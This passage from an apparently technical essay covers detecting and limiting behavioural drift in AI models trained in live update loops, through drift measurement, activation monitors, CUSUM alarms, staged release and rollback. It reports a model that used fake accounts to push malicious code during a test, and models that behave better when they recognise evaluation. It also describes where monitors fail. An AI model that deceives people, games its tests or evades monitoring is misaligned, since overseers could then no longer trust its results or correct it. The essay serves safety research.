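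Such causes may account for much of what outsiders detect. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent hourly queries to 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. An update loop is unlikely to explain those, since a host would normally serve the published weights unchanged. The hosts may have changed their software, hardware or numerical precision, or substituted another model, but the method can't distinguish between these causes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

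Even when a company announces a new model, outsiders can't identify what changed its behaviour. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared four models with their renamed successors and found that harmful responses became more common in some families and less common in others. They note that API access reveals nothing about training data, alignment methods or moderation filters. Measurement error is another problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that several outside studies, including those by Chen and Kirgis, don't state how small a shift they could detect.

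Better measurements would still not identify the cause, because outsiders can't rerun updates or change the gain, and they rarely know when a company has changed its rules or intervened.

### What a developer would have to record

To settle the question after an incident, a developer would need to have saved the following beforehand:

- **The full training state at each update.** This includes the weights, random seeds, reward model and running averages.
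- **All the data collected, including discarded examples.** Without the discards, Cursor could not have studied the tasks on which Composer broke its tool calls.
- **The score from each reward separately.** Developers could then compare outputs with and without a trait, as OpenAI did with the goblins.
- **A dated record of every change.** It should cover rewards, data filters, system prompts and the software that runs the model, along with any candidate versions that failed the release tests.
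- **Reactions from users who stay on an older checkpoint.** A small, randomly chosen group would show whether users themselves had changed.

Running 20 simultaneous reruns on a live product would split the users into 20 groups, so each update would have a twentieth of its normal data. Because the escape cost S is proportional to batch size, an exponential factor of 10,000 would fall to about 1.6, and the reruns might escape frequently even if the original loop almost never would. Collecting data for 20 times as long would restore the batch size but stretch a five-hour cycle to about four days.

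Outsiders would need the dated list of changes, the rate of the behaviour at each checkpoint, and the number of reruns that reproduced the shift at the normal gain and at a lower one. A developer could publish all of this without releasing its weights or users' conversations. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose changes to components such as system prompts and filters within a fixed period. They also cite Replicate, a hosting company that labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so researchers can check whether two tests used the same version. These measures would help outsiders rule out replacements and product changes, but identifying an escape would still require the developer's reruns.

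## Measuring whether a model's behaviour has moved

The push test and the reruns work only if a developer can tell a real change between two checkpoints from noise. This is hard because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the AI judges that usually score its answers make mistakes. If one checkpoint flatters users in 12% of test conversations and the next in 15%, the model's behaviour may not have changed.

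Kaplan sets out a method for measuring changes in a model's behaviour, based on how laboratories check a scale. A scale should give the same reading twice for the same object, give correct readings for known weights, and have a stated precision.

### Weighing the same model twice

Each test question targets one tendency, such as whether the model would let its operator shut it down. Kaplan used 30 questions on accepting oversight and 30 on self-interest. The self-interest questions test whether the model declines resources or access its task doesn't require. Each of the 60 questions came in six wordings, making 180 prompts per topic. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark. Every version of a model answered every prompt twice, and a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each answer as aligned or not.

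Each comparison pairs the two versions' answers to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Different wordings of the same question tend to get similar answers, so the analysis counts each question, rather than each wording, as independent evidence. Treating every answer as independent would understate the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

The null test compares two sets of answers from the same version, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. In a test of this size, a move from 12% to 15% would therefore be very little evidence that the model's behaviour had changed.

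To find the source of the noise, Kaplan had the judge score 600 replies a second time, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge contributed between 2% and 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness contributed most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge.

At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, when it reasoned before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, because their answers varied more. Even for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, detecting a one-point drift would take about 300 questions.

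Single updates in an update loop are often small, so a developer should compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor to catch slow declines that release tests can miss. The developer also has to retest the reference alongside each new checkpoint, because Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

The null test also improves estimates of how often escapes occur. Suppose a model's refusal rate, measured at each checkpoint, varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 4 points, and repeated measurements of one checkpoint vary with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the variances leaves a real fluctuation of √(16 − 9), or about 2.6 points. If the pull back to normal grows in proportion to the distance, then for a move of distance d,

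$$\exp(S/\varepsilon) = \exp\!\left(\frac{d^2}{2V}\right)$$

where V is the variance of the fluctuations. For a move of 10 points, the uncorrected variance of 16 gives 23, while the corrected variance of 7 gives about 1,300. An analyst who ignored the measurement noise would expect escapes far too often.

When a comparison finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed, given as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. These ranges vary widely. One null result ruled out a change of more than 3 points in self-interest, while another was compatible with a fall of 9 points.

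### Known doses of harmful data

For known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each resulting model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers. This baseline matters because fine-tuning on correct answers also changed the models. It lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points from the original model in Llama, and by 31 points in Qwen without reasoning.

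Reasoning is a setting in Qwen, so the same weights can answer with or without it. The table shows how many percentage points the self-interest scores changed from the reference, along with a reading of the model's internal state.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
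| Internal power-seeking reading, % of full shift | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily drifting behaviour, and the internal reading drifted steadily too. Answers to new medical questions followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training data were harmful, the model gave harmful advice 42% of the time without reasoning and 2% of the time with it. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off and lost 19 points when 75% of the data were harmful.

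In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, a little reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift. The measured drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain. Less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model did not appear to be covering up bad intentions.

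Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, and that its original safety training can take effect again when the model reasons. With reasoning on, every version also scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to show. This ceiling effect can't explain most of a 30-point gap.

Evaluators should test a model with reasoning both on and off, because companies change this setting in live products. Anthropic, for example, lowered Claude Code's default in 2026. Such a change could expose drift that had built up over many updates.

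The result also makes escapes harder to identify. If harmful influence accumulated slowly over many updates, the model's answers might stay normal for a long time and then change abruptly, as they would in an escape, even though the underlying state had been drifting steadily. This is an inference, because each dose was a separate fine-tune and not a stage in one continuing loop.

The study covers two small models, three tendencies and a chat format, and the drift came from deliberately harmful data. The evidence for a sudden change at 90% is one training run each at 90%, 95% and 99%, though the three runs agree.

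### Reading the model's internal state

The internal readings in the table come from the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Many tendencies correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, researchers collect activations that go with a trait and others that go with its opposite, average each group, and subtract:

$$u = \frac{\bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-}}{\|\bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-}\|}$$

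Here z̄⁺ and z̄⁻ are the two averages, and u is the trait direction. To track a model, they run the same neutral prompts through each checkpoint k and measure how far its average activation z̄ₖ has moved along u since the starting checkpoint:

$$\Delta_k = (\bar z_k - \bar z_0)\cdot u$$

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one version of this idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, from which it automatically produces the two groups of responses. Developers can use the resulting direction to monitor or suppress the trait while the model is running.

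Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that contradict it, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. They then fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and, every ten training steps, used 115 neutral prompts to measure movement along all seven trait directions. They used a statistical model, fitted to runs on four datasets, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these measurements.

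They tested this monitor on 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 2% of the safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% but raised false alarms on 25.5%. Training loss, the number developers watch most closely, missed 47%.

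The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behaviour changed in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. Its main advantage is that processing 115 prompts takes much less compute than a full behavioural test and can show when one is needed.

Internal readings also shift after harmless changes. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's reading for power-seeking, and training on harmful advice instead added only about half that distance. Yet the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse on self-interest. Nghiem and colleagues tested for this problem by training on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe answers moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones. The monitor still separated the two cases well because it used the pattern across all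 seven traits, not only the total distance.

When Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor fitted to smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own data cut the misses to 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibrating it for them didn't restore reliable detection. This is a serious limit for an update loop, where each round may start from weights that have already drifted. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, so the same monitor may not work for a loop like Composer's, which uses reinforcement learning.

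### How training methods differ

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026) compares how different training methods affect behaviour that the training did not target. Elcock, Shen and colleagues trained four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then measured 15 dimensions of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and bias.

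Supervised fine-tuning moved each dimension by an average of 5.0 percentage points, up or down, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Out of 60 comparisons per method (15 dimensions in each of four models), supervised fine-tuning produced a clear shift in 18 and reinforcement learning in 3. A third method, supervised training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, fell in between. In tests on two of the models, the strongest penalty roughly halved the average drift, from 4.7 points to 2.3. It also reduced improvements, because it penalises movement in any direction.

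I am cautious about concluding that reinforcement learning is safer for an update loop. The supervised runs used a learning rate two to four times as high and took more than twice as many steps, so part of the difference may come from how far each run could move the weights. The reinforcement learning also included a small penalty of its own, and each combination of model, method and task had only one run. Most importantly, the reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions and passing tests, which a computer can check, whereas rewards based on users' ratings can favour flattery directly.

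The study also followed models through training. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse early on and then partly recovered. Even during the recovery, the models kept moving further from their starting point internally. A model whose answers have returned to normal may therefore not have returned to its old state. In the theory's terms, it could have the same refusal rate at a different x, perhaps one closer to an escape.

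For seven of the dimensions, Elcock and colleagues compared the model's behaviour with how clearly its activations separated examples of a tendency from examples of its opposite. Changes in the two were correlated for all seven, from 0.57 for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Activations therefore provide some information about behaviour, but they can't replace testing it.

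### Where to put the probes

An overall score can hide an escape in progress. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested Qwen on seven dimensions after fully harmful training. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the scores for self-interest and acceptance of oversight fell by about 18 and 16 points. Elcock and colleagues found something similar across 60 measurements. After supervised fine-tuning, 30 got worse and 28 got better, so much of the change would have cancelled out in an average.

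Averaging scores across dimensions can hide a large fall in one of them. Suppose a developer measures ten dimensions, each with a standard error of 3 points, and one of them falls by 12 points. That fall is four standard errors, so it is easy to detect on its own. But the average of all ten falls by only 1.2 points, or 1.3 times its standard error, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

Knowing the likely escape route also makes drift easier to detect. If the push test shows that flattery, agreement with false claims and reluctance to criticise tend to grow together, the developer can average them into one score. When each worsens by 6 points, each change is only two standard errors, but the change in the average is about 3.5 standard errors. The developer should choose the combination before looking at the results, since anyone who searches enough combinations will find one that seems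 to have moved.

Kaplan chose self-interest because it had moved more than any other dimension, then wrote new questions for the main experiment and measured a fall of 12 points instead of 18. Some shrinkage is normal when a measurement stands out partly by luck, so a developer who notices one dimension moving should confirm it with new questions.

Probes should also cover behaviour that the model rarely shows today, because an escape would move the model towards such behaviour. For a usually candid assistant, the probes might include a user who insists on a false claim, asks for praise of weak work, or objects to a correct answer. These situations may be rare in ordinary conversations.

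When questions are easy, the model rarely fails, and a change in its failure rate takes many answers to detect. Detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8% takes about 5,800 independent answers from each checkpoint, while a doubling from 10% to 20% takes about 200. The best probes are therefore difficult enough that the current model sometimes fails. The questions were too easy for Qwen with reasoning on. Almost all of its answers earned the top score, which left little room to detect improvement or small differences between versions.

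A large test can still miss changes in behaviour if its questions are too narrow. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called DriftCheck in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. It contains 10,000 one-line prompts, half harmless and half harmful. It can measure refusals precisely, but it would probably miss an assistant that had started to flatter its users.

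The pushed copies described earlier can be used to check how sensitive these probes are. A developer could fine-tune one copy to flatter slightly, another moderately and a third strongly, then check that the probe ranks them in that order. If the probe can't distinguish the slightly pushed copy from the original, it probably won't catch an escape that has moved the model only that far. Putting bad examples in the prompt is not a good substitute for fine-tuning. When Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, the original Qwen's self-interest score did not measurably change. The main effect was that the model often ran out of tokens before answering.

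### When the model recognises the test

All of these behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as it does with real users. But models can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes drift harder to measure because a model might behave better when it notices a test, and how often it notices can change from one checkpoint to the next.

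Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it treats a situation as real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 32% of tests, the measured rate is 7.4%. Suppose a later checkpoint misbehaves in 12% of cases it treats as real and still in 2% of the tests it recognises, but now recognises 43% of tests. The measured rate is then 7.7%, so a real increase of 2 points appears as an increase of about 0.3, which is too small for most evaluations to detect. Comparing two checkpoints therefore doesn't remove the error caused by a change in test awareness, although it does cancel a judge's constant errors.

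The recognition rates in this example come from recent Anthropic models, which are separate releases and not successive checkpoints of one loop. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's internal audits, which look for signs in a model's activations that it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Such signs appeared in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The paper objects that Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results for awareness without this information.

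This uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

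Misbehaviour in a test counts as evidence even if the model believed the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour in a test the model can recognise is weaker evidence, because the model might have acted differently elsewhere.

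Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain the results of Kaplan's experiments. AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test, but answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no less than answers to the others. The original Qwen and its medical fine-tunes mentioned being tested about equally often, on 11% to 15% of prompts. Mentions reached 75% when the prompt contained 100 harmful examples, the condition in which behaviour didn't change. These checks are less reassuring about a model that recognises a test without mentioning it or deliberately hides its drift.

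An update loop might even select for models that recognise when they are being tested. If a developer rejects every candidate that fails a fixed release test, candidates that behave well only in that test will survive. No experiment cited here measures how strong this selection would be, but the possibility is a good reason to keep some probes out of the release decision and to replace them regularly.

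Developers of live products have an advantage here because, with users' permission, they can give both checkpoints the opening of a real conversation and compare the replies. They could also examine each checkpoint's activations or written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. If those signs are more common in one checkpoint than in the other, the two scores may not be comparable.

Monitoring a model in actual use avoids the need for an artificial test, but it is also becoming harder. The monitors are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that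 some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

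## Setting alarms and limiting an escape

A developer can rarely decide from one checkpoint's results whether to stop an update loop. Suppose an assistant normally fails 1% of its behavioural probes, and the developer wants to know quickly if that rate rises to 3%. With 200 independent probes per checkpoint, the expected number of failures is two at the normal rate and six at the higher one. But a healthy model will fail six or more probes at about one checkpoint in 60, and a model at the higher rate will fail fewer than six at almost half of its checkpoints.

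### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, combines results across checkpoints. It keeps a running total C and updates it after every probe:

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

The step ℓ is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the higher failure rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. A failure adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, to the total, and a pass adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.0204. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of passes can't offset a later rise in failures.

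At the normal rate, the average step is −0.0092, so the total keeps returning to zero. At the 3% rate, the average step is 0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or about 0.0132. The total then takes roughly 875 probes to reach an alarm threshold of ln(100,000), about 11.5. That is four to five checkpoints, or about 22 hours at a five-hour cycle.

A standard result guarantees that false alarms are at least 100,000 probes apart on average, which is 500 checkpoints or about 104 days. The guarantee is very loose here. At the normal rate, the total leaves zero about once every 220 probes, and each time it has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching the threshold before returning to zero. False alarms are therefore at least 11 million probes apart on average, or more than 50,000 checkpoints. Lowering the threshold to ln(1,000) would still keep false alarms over 500 checkpoints apart on average, and would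 cut the detection time to about 525 probes, or under three checkpoints.

A developer who watches 20 behaviours has 20 chances of a false alarm. Adding ln(20) to each threshold compensates for this but delays detection by about 230 probes. The delay depends on the number of probes, so running 1,000 per checkpoint would often reveal the change at the first affected checkpoint.

These figures assume that probes fail independently. Suppose instead that the 200 probes are 40 questions in five wordings each, and the model always fails all five wordings or none. Each failed question then adds 5.5 to the total, and three failures close together set off the alarm at the original threshold. At the normal failure rate, this causes a false alarm about once every 30 checkpoints, or roughly once a week.

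Scoring each question only once restores the protection against false alarms but leaves 40 probes per checkpoint, so detection takes about 22 checkpoints, or four and a half days. In practice, answers to different wordings of a question are less closely linked. If correlation triples the variance, as it did in some of Kaplan's comparisons, 200 probes are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and detection takes about 13 checkpoints.

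An error in the baseline can also cause false alarms. The total drifts upward whenever the true failure rate is above about 1.8%, so if the normal rate were really 2%, the alarm would go off every few days with nothing wrong.

### Whether a day is soon enough

An alarm is useful only if it arrives before the escape is over. The QuantEcon lecture on Cho and colleagues measures how long the fast part of an escape lasted in 50 simulations at a gain of 0.005. The fast part runs from the last period in which the government's estimated slope was below −0.9, close to its starting value of −1, until the government's beliefs left the circle of radius 5. Its median length was 0.35 units of time, or about 70 updates, compared with a median wait of 366 updates for the whole escape.

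The lecture also computes the "changed-measure" path, which assumes an unbroken run of favourable shocks. This path covers the same final stretch in 0.26 units of time, or about 52 updates. That is an underestimate, so a developer who uses it to plan an alarm errs on the safe side by expecting less time than there is.

If the final run also lasted 0.35 units of time at other gains, which the lecture did not test, its length at a five-hour cycle would be:

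| Gain ε | Final run (updates) | Final run (time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 70 | 15 days |
| 0.02 | 18 | 4 days |
| 0.05 | 7 | 35 hours |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 18 hours |

A 22-hour delay is short compared with the first two and longer than the last. The comparison is somewhat optimistic because the CUSUM example assumes the failure rate jumps to 3% at once. In an escape, the rate would probably climb gradually, so the CUSUM total would grow slowly at first.

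Escapes can become much rarer without becoming much slower. For a simple system with one stable state, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) compares the wait for an excursion of size L with the time the excursion takes. With noise of strength σ, the wait grows like exp(L²/σ²), while the excursion time grows only like log(L/σ). Raising L/σ from 2 to 4 makes the wait about 160,000 times as long but the excursion only twice as long.

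For an update loop, this suggests that larger batches make escapes much rarer but give little extra time to respond once one begins. A smaller gain makes escapes much rarer and also gives more time to respond, because each update moves the model less.

### Rising variance and slower recovery

Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for signals that precede abrupt changes in a system. The best known come from "critical slowing down". As a state becomes less stable, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and successive readings become more alike. The one-number learner showed the same pattern as its feedback b approached 1.

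These signals can warn that a rest point is about to become unstable, but *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that they may emerge only very close to the tipping point. They are less suited to escapes, because local recovery can remain healthy throughout a transition caused by noise, as Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) show in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*.

They also work out a case in which the two risks grow together but at different speeds. A stable state disappears when a slowly changing parameter reaches a critical value. Close to that value, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, and the barrier to escape is proportional to the distance to the power 3/2. Halving the distance therefore reduces the recovery rate by only 29% but lowers the barrier by 65%. If exp(S/ε) had been 10,000, it would fall to about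 26, so the expected wait for an escape would drop sharply while a developer monitoring recovery times saw a modest change.

False alarms are possible too. Chekroun and Lucarini describe a two-variable system whose recovery rates never change. As its two modes of fluctuation become nearly parallel, they amplify ordinary noise, so the variance rises about a thousandfold and the correlation between successive readings reaches 0.9997. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) report in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that whole classes of systems always show early-warning signals but never go through an abrupt transition.

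Ecologists have debated whether the same signals could forecast purely random transitions. Boettiger and Hastings argue that they can't. They simulated many series from a system with only one stable state, so it had no second state to tip into, and selected those in which chance produced a deviation of about 3.6 standard deviations. Variance and autocorrelation still tended to rise just before the deviation. The rise was part of the excursion itself, so anyone relying on it would have only as long as the excursion lasted to act.

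Looking only at time series that tipped makes the signals seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings described this selection error in an earlier paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). The error would be easy to make with AI incidents, because engineers study the weeks before a failure much more closely than uneventful weeks. Suppose escapes occur in one month out of 100, and a signal precedes 80% of them but also appears in 10% of quiet months. When the signal appears, the chance of an escape that month is only about 7%.

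A related mistake is to try many measures, filters and thresholds until one fits past events. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) cautions that signals chosen this way can both miss real events and raise false alarms when used for forecasting. A developer should therefore fix the rule in advance and test it on quiet periods as well.

Scientists may be unable to predict such events even with excellent records. *Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) analysed an ice core that records abrupt warmings during the last ice age. It ruled out a loss of stability as the cause and concluded that noise had probably triggered the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict. The cause remains disputed.

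### Watching movement along the route

A better use of the theory may be to watch for movement in the likely direction of escape. Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, show how much the choice of measure matters. In a system with two variables, x and y, the variance of x + y, which lay almost along the escape route, rose clearly as the tipping point approached, while the variance of x − y, which lay almost at right angles to the route, hardly changed.

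The same was true of a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. The variance of the circulation's strength, the obvious thing to measure, doubled before the collapse. The sum of the scaled temperature and salinity differences gave a much stronger and steadier signal, while another combination of the two gave almost no signal.

These systems were losing stability, so applying the result to escapes in an update loop is an inference. The reason to try it is that rare, large fluctuations concentrate around the most likely route even when the rest point is stable. If r is a unit vector along the predicted route, the quantity to track is

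$$u_n = r\cdot(x_n - x^*)$$

where x_n contains the measured behaviours and x\* their normal values. The developer can take r from the push test and run a CUSUM on u.

Developers can also use the push test to decide where to set the alarm. If pushes of up to 6 points die out and larger ones grow, an alarm at 4 points leaves some time to act. When it goes off, the developer can measure the average update at the current checkpoint. If that update points back towards normal, closer monitoring may be enough, but if it points outward, waiting for more evidence is risky.

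Alarms cannot protect some loops, which have to be changed instead. In the inflation model at a gain of 0.02, ordinary fluctuations are much larger than the push needed for an escape, so any alarm set below the danger point would sound almost constantly.

### Making escapes rarer

Lowering the gain is the simplest change, but it slows learning. A learner with a gain of 0.02 and a five-hour cycle takes about a week to make half of the adjustment to a real change in its users. Halving the gain to 0.01 increases that to about two weeks.

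Larger batches avoid this drawback if the product has enough traffic. Otherwise the developer has to collect data for longer or pool data from several checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older checkpoints would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model strengthens the pull back to normal, provided the reference behaves as intended. In the Gaussian formula for a one-number learner, S is proportional to that pull, so a 50% stronger pull would raise an exponential factor of 100 to 1,000.

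No published study appears to have measured this effect on escapes, but Elcock and colleagues measured it on ordinary drift from supervised fine-tuning. Their strongest penalty, 0.5, roughly halved the drift, while penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 reduced the average only from 4.7 points to 4.3 and 3.8. Of 112 measurements, 32 showed a clear shift without a penalty, compared with 33 at 0.05, 27 at 0.1 and 13 at 0.5.

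Stopping training early was not a reliable substitute for a penalty. When one model trained on mathematics without a penalty, its score for following instructions had already dropped by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested, and by the last checkpoint it had dropped by 11.8 points.

Replay can also hold a model near its old behaviour. Its drawbacks are mainly practical. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rate its storage needs as high and those of penalties as low, and they note unresolved privacy concerns about keeping old data. For a product that learns from conversations, replay could mean keeping users' messages long after the model first trained on them.

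Developers can also keep the model within a chosen region. Economists call the equivalent rule a projection facility, which Williams describes as a restriction on updates that keeps a learner's estimates inside a permitted set. Developers could, for example, reject any checkpoint that refuses more than 8% of requests in release tests. This limits the damage in the behaviours the tests measure, but it doesn't remove whatever is causing the drift. If the average update starts to raise the refusal rate once it passes 5%, a model that passes 5% will drift up to the 8% limit and stay there, so the limit should be below 5%. A tight limit will sometimes block good changes too.

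### Trying suppressed actions and fixing the learner's mistake

The code-suggestion learner never recovers from an escape because it stops collecting data. Suppose its estimate has fallen to 0.20 when users would accept 40% of these suggestions. If the product shows the suggestion on 1% of occasions regardless of the estimate, at a gain of 0.02 the estimate takes about 15 showings, or 1,500 occasions, to climb back above 0.25. Under Cursor's simplified reward, this exploration lowers the average reward by at most 0.0025 per occasion, even if nobody accepts, while wrongly withholding the suggestion lowers it by 0.15.

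Exploration is riskier when the suppressed action could harm someone. An assistant shouldn't give users dangerous medical advice to learn how they rate it. Exploration can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. If users reward flattery, showing them more of it produces more data in its favour, so the developer needs to check the reward first. A little exploration may also not be enough, as in the superposition task.

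Repairing the misspecification has the strongest evidence, at least in a simple model. In Williams's simulations, the monopolist's large escapes disappeared once its model of demand was correct.

The mistake is hard to find because the learner's own data seem to confirm it. Randomly varying a price or the length of answers, as in the earlier checklist, can expose it, though each trial slightly reduces profit or quality. Jackson and colleagues are optimistic that users help find such mistakes in live training. They describe each attempt to exploit the reward as essentially a bug report, which fits Composer's two shortcuts.

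### Releasing in stages

A developer can also give each new checkpoint to a small share of users first. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations an hour, and its rate of bad replies rises from 1% to 3%. If detecting the change takes 22 hours, full deployment would produce about 44,000 extra bad replies, while deployment to 5% of users would produce about 2,200.

Testing each checkpoint with the small group first slows releases. If each test lasts 22 hours, the developer must either release about once a day or run four or five tests at the same time. Running more probes before release would shorten the delay, but probes can miss problems that appear only with real users.

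Staging also changes the training data, because if most users stay on an older checkpoint, most new data come from it. This weakens the feedback that drives an escape but brings back the problem of training on another model's data. Training only on data from the small group on the newer checkpoint would avoid that problem, but it would make each batch far noisier.

### When rollback works

Restoring an older checkpoint is the fastest fix, and for a true escape it may be enough. The loop returns to the same stable rest point, and another escape would require another unlikely run of data. If escapes occur every 1,000 updates on average, and detecting and reversing one takes 10 updates, the model spends about 1% of its time away from normal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the model can do in those 10 updates.

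Rolling back a model helps only temporarily if the cause of the drift remains. If the reward is faulty, the average update will move the restored model along the same path again. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o removed the flattery from the product, but retraining with the same mix of rewards would probably have brought it back.

The collected data can cause a relapse too. Suppose a developer trains each version from a fixed base model on the last 99 batches, and the most recent 20 came from a model that had escaped. Restoring the old weights changes what users see that day, but a fifth of the data in the next training run still comes from the escaped model. The last of those batches won't leave the window for 99 updates, or about three weeks. The developer has to remove all 20 batches from the training data and should keep them for investigation. The same applies to a reward model trained on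 ratings from that period, and to the optimiser's running averages.

The checkpoint just before the alarm is usually the wrong one to restore, because the change began before the CUSUM total reached the threshold. The last time the total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. Going back somewhat further is safer, since a model can change internally before its answers do.

If escapes arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of a second one within a tenth of the mean wait is about 10%. If a model behaved well for 1,000 updates before it first misbehaved, and misbehaves again 50 updates after a rollback, the cause is more likely to be a faulty reward, contaminated data or a change in its users than another chance escape. The developer should then stop updating and keep the restored checkpoint in service until the cause is clear. On a five-hour update cycle, each week of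 waiting means about 34 missed updates.
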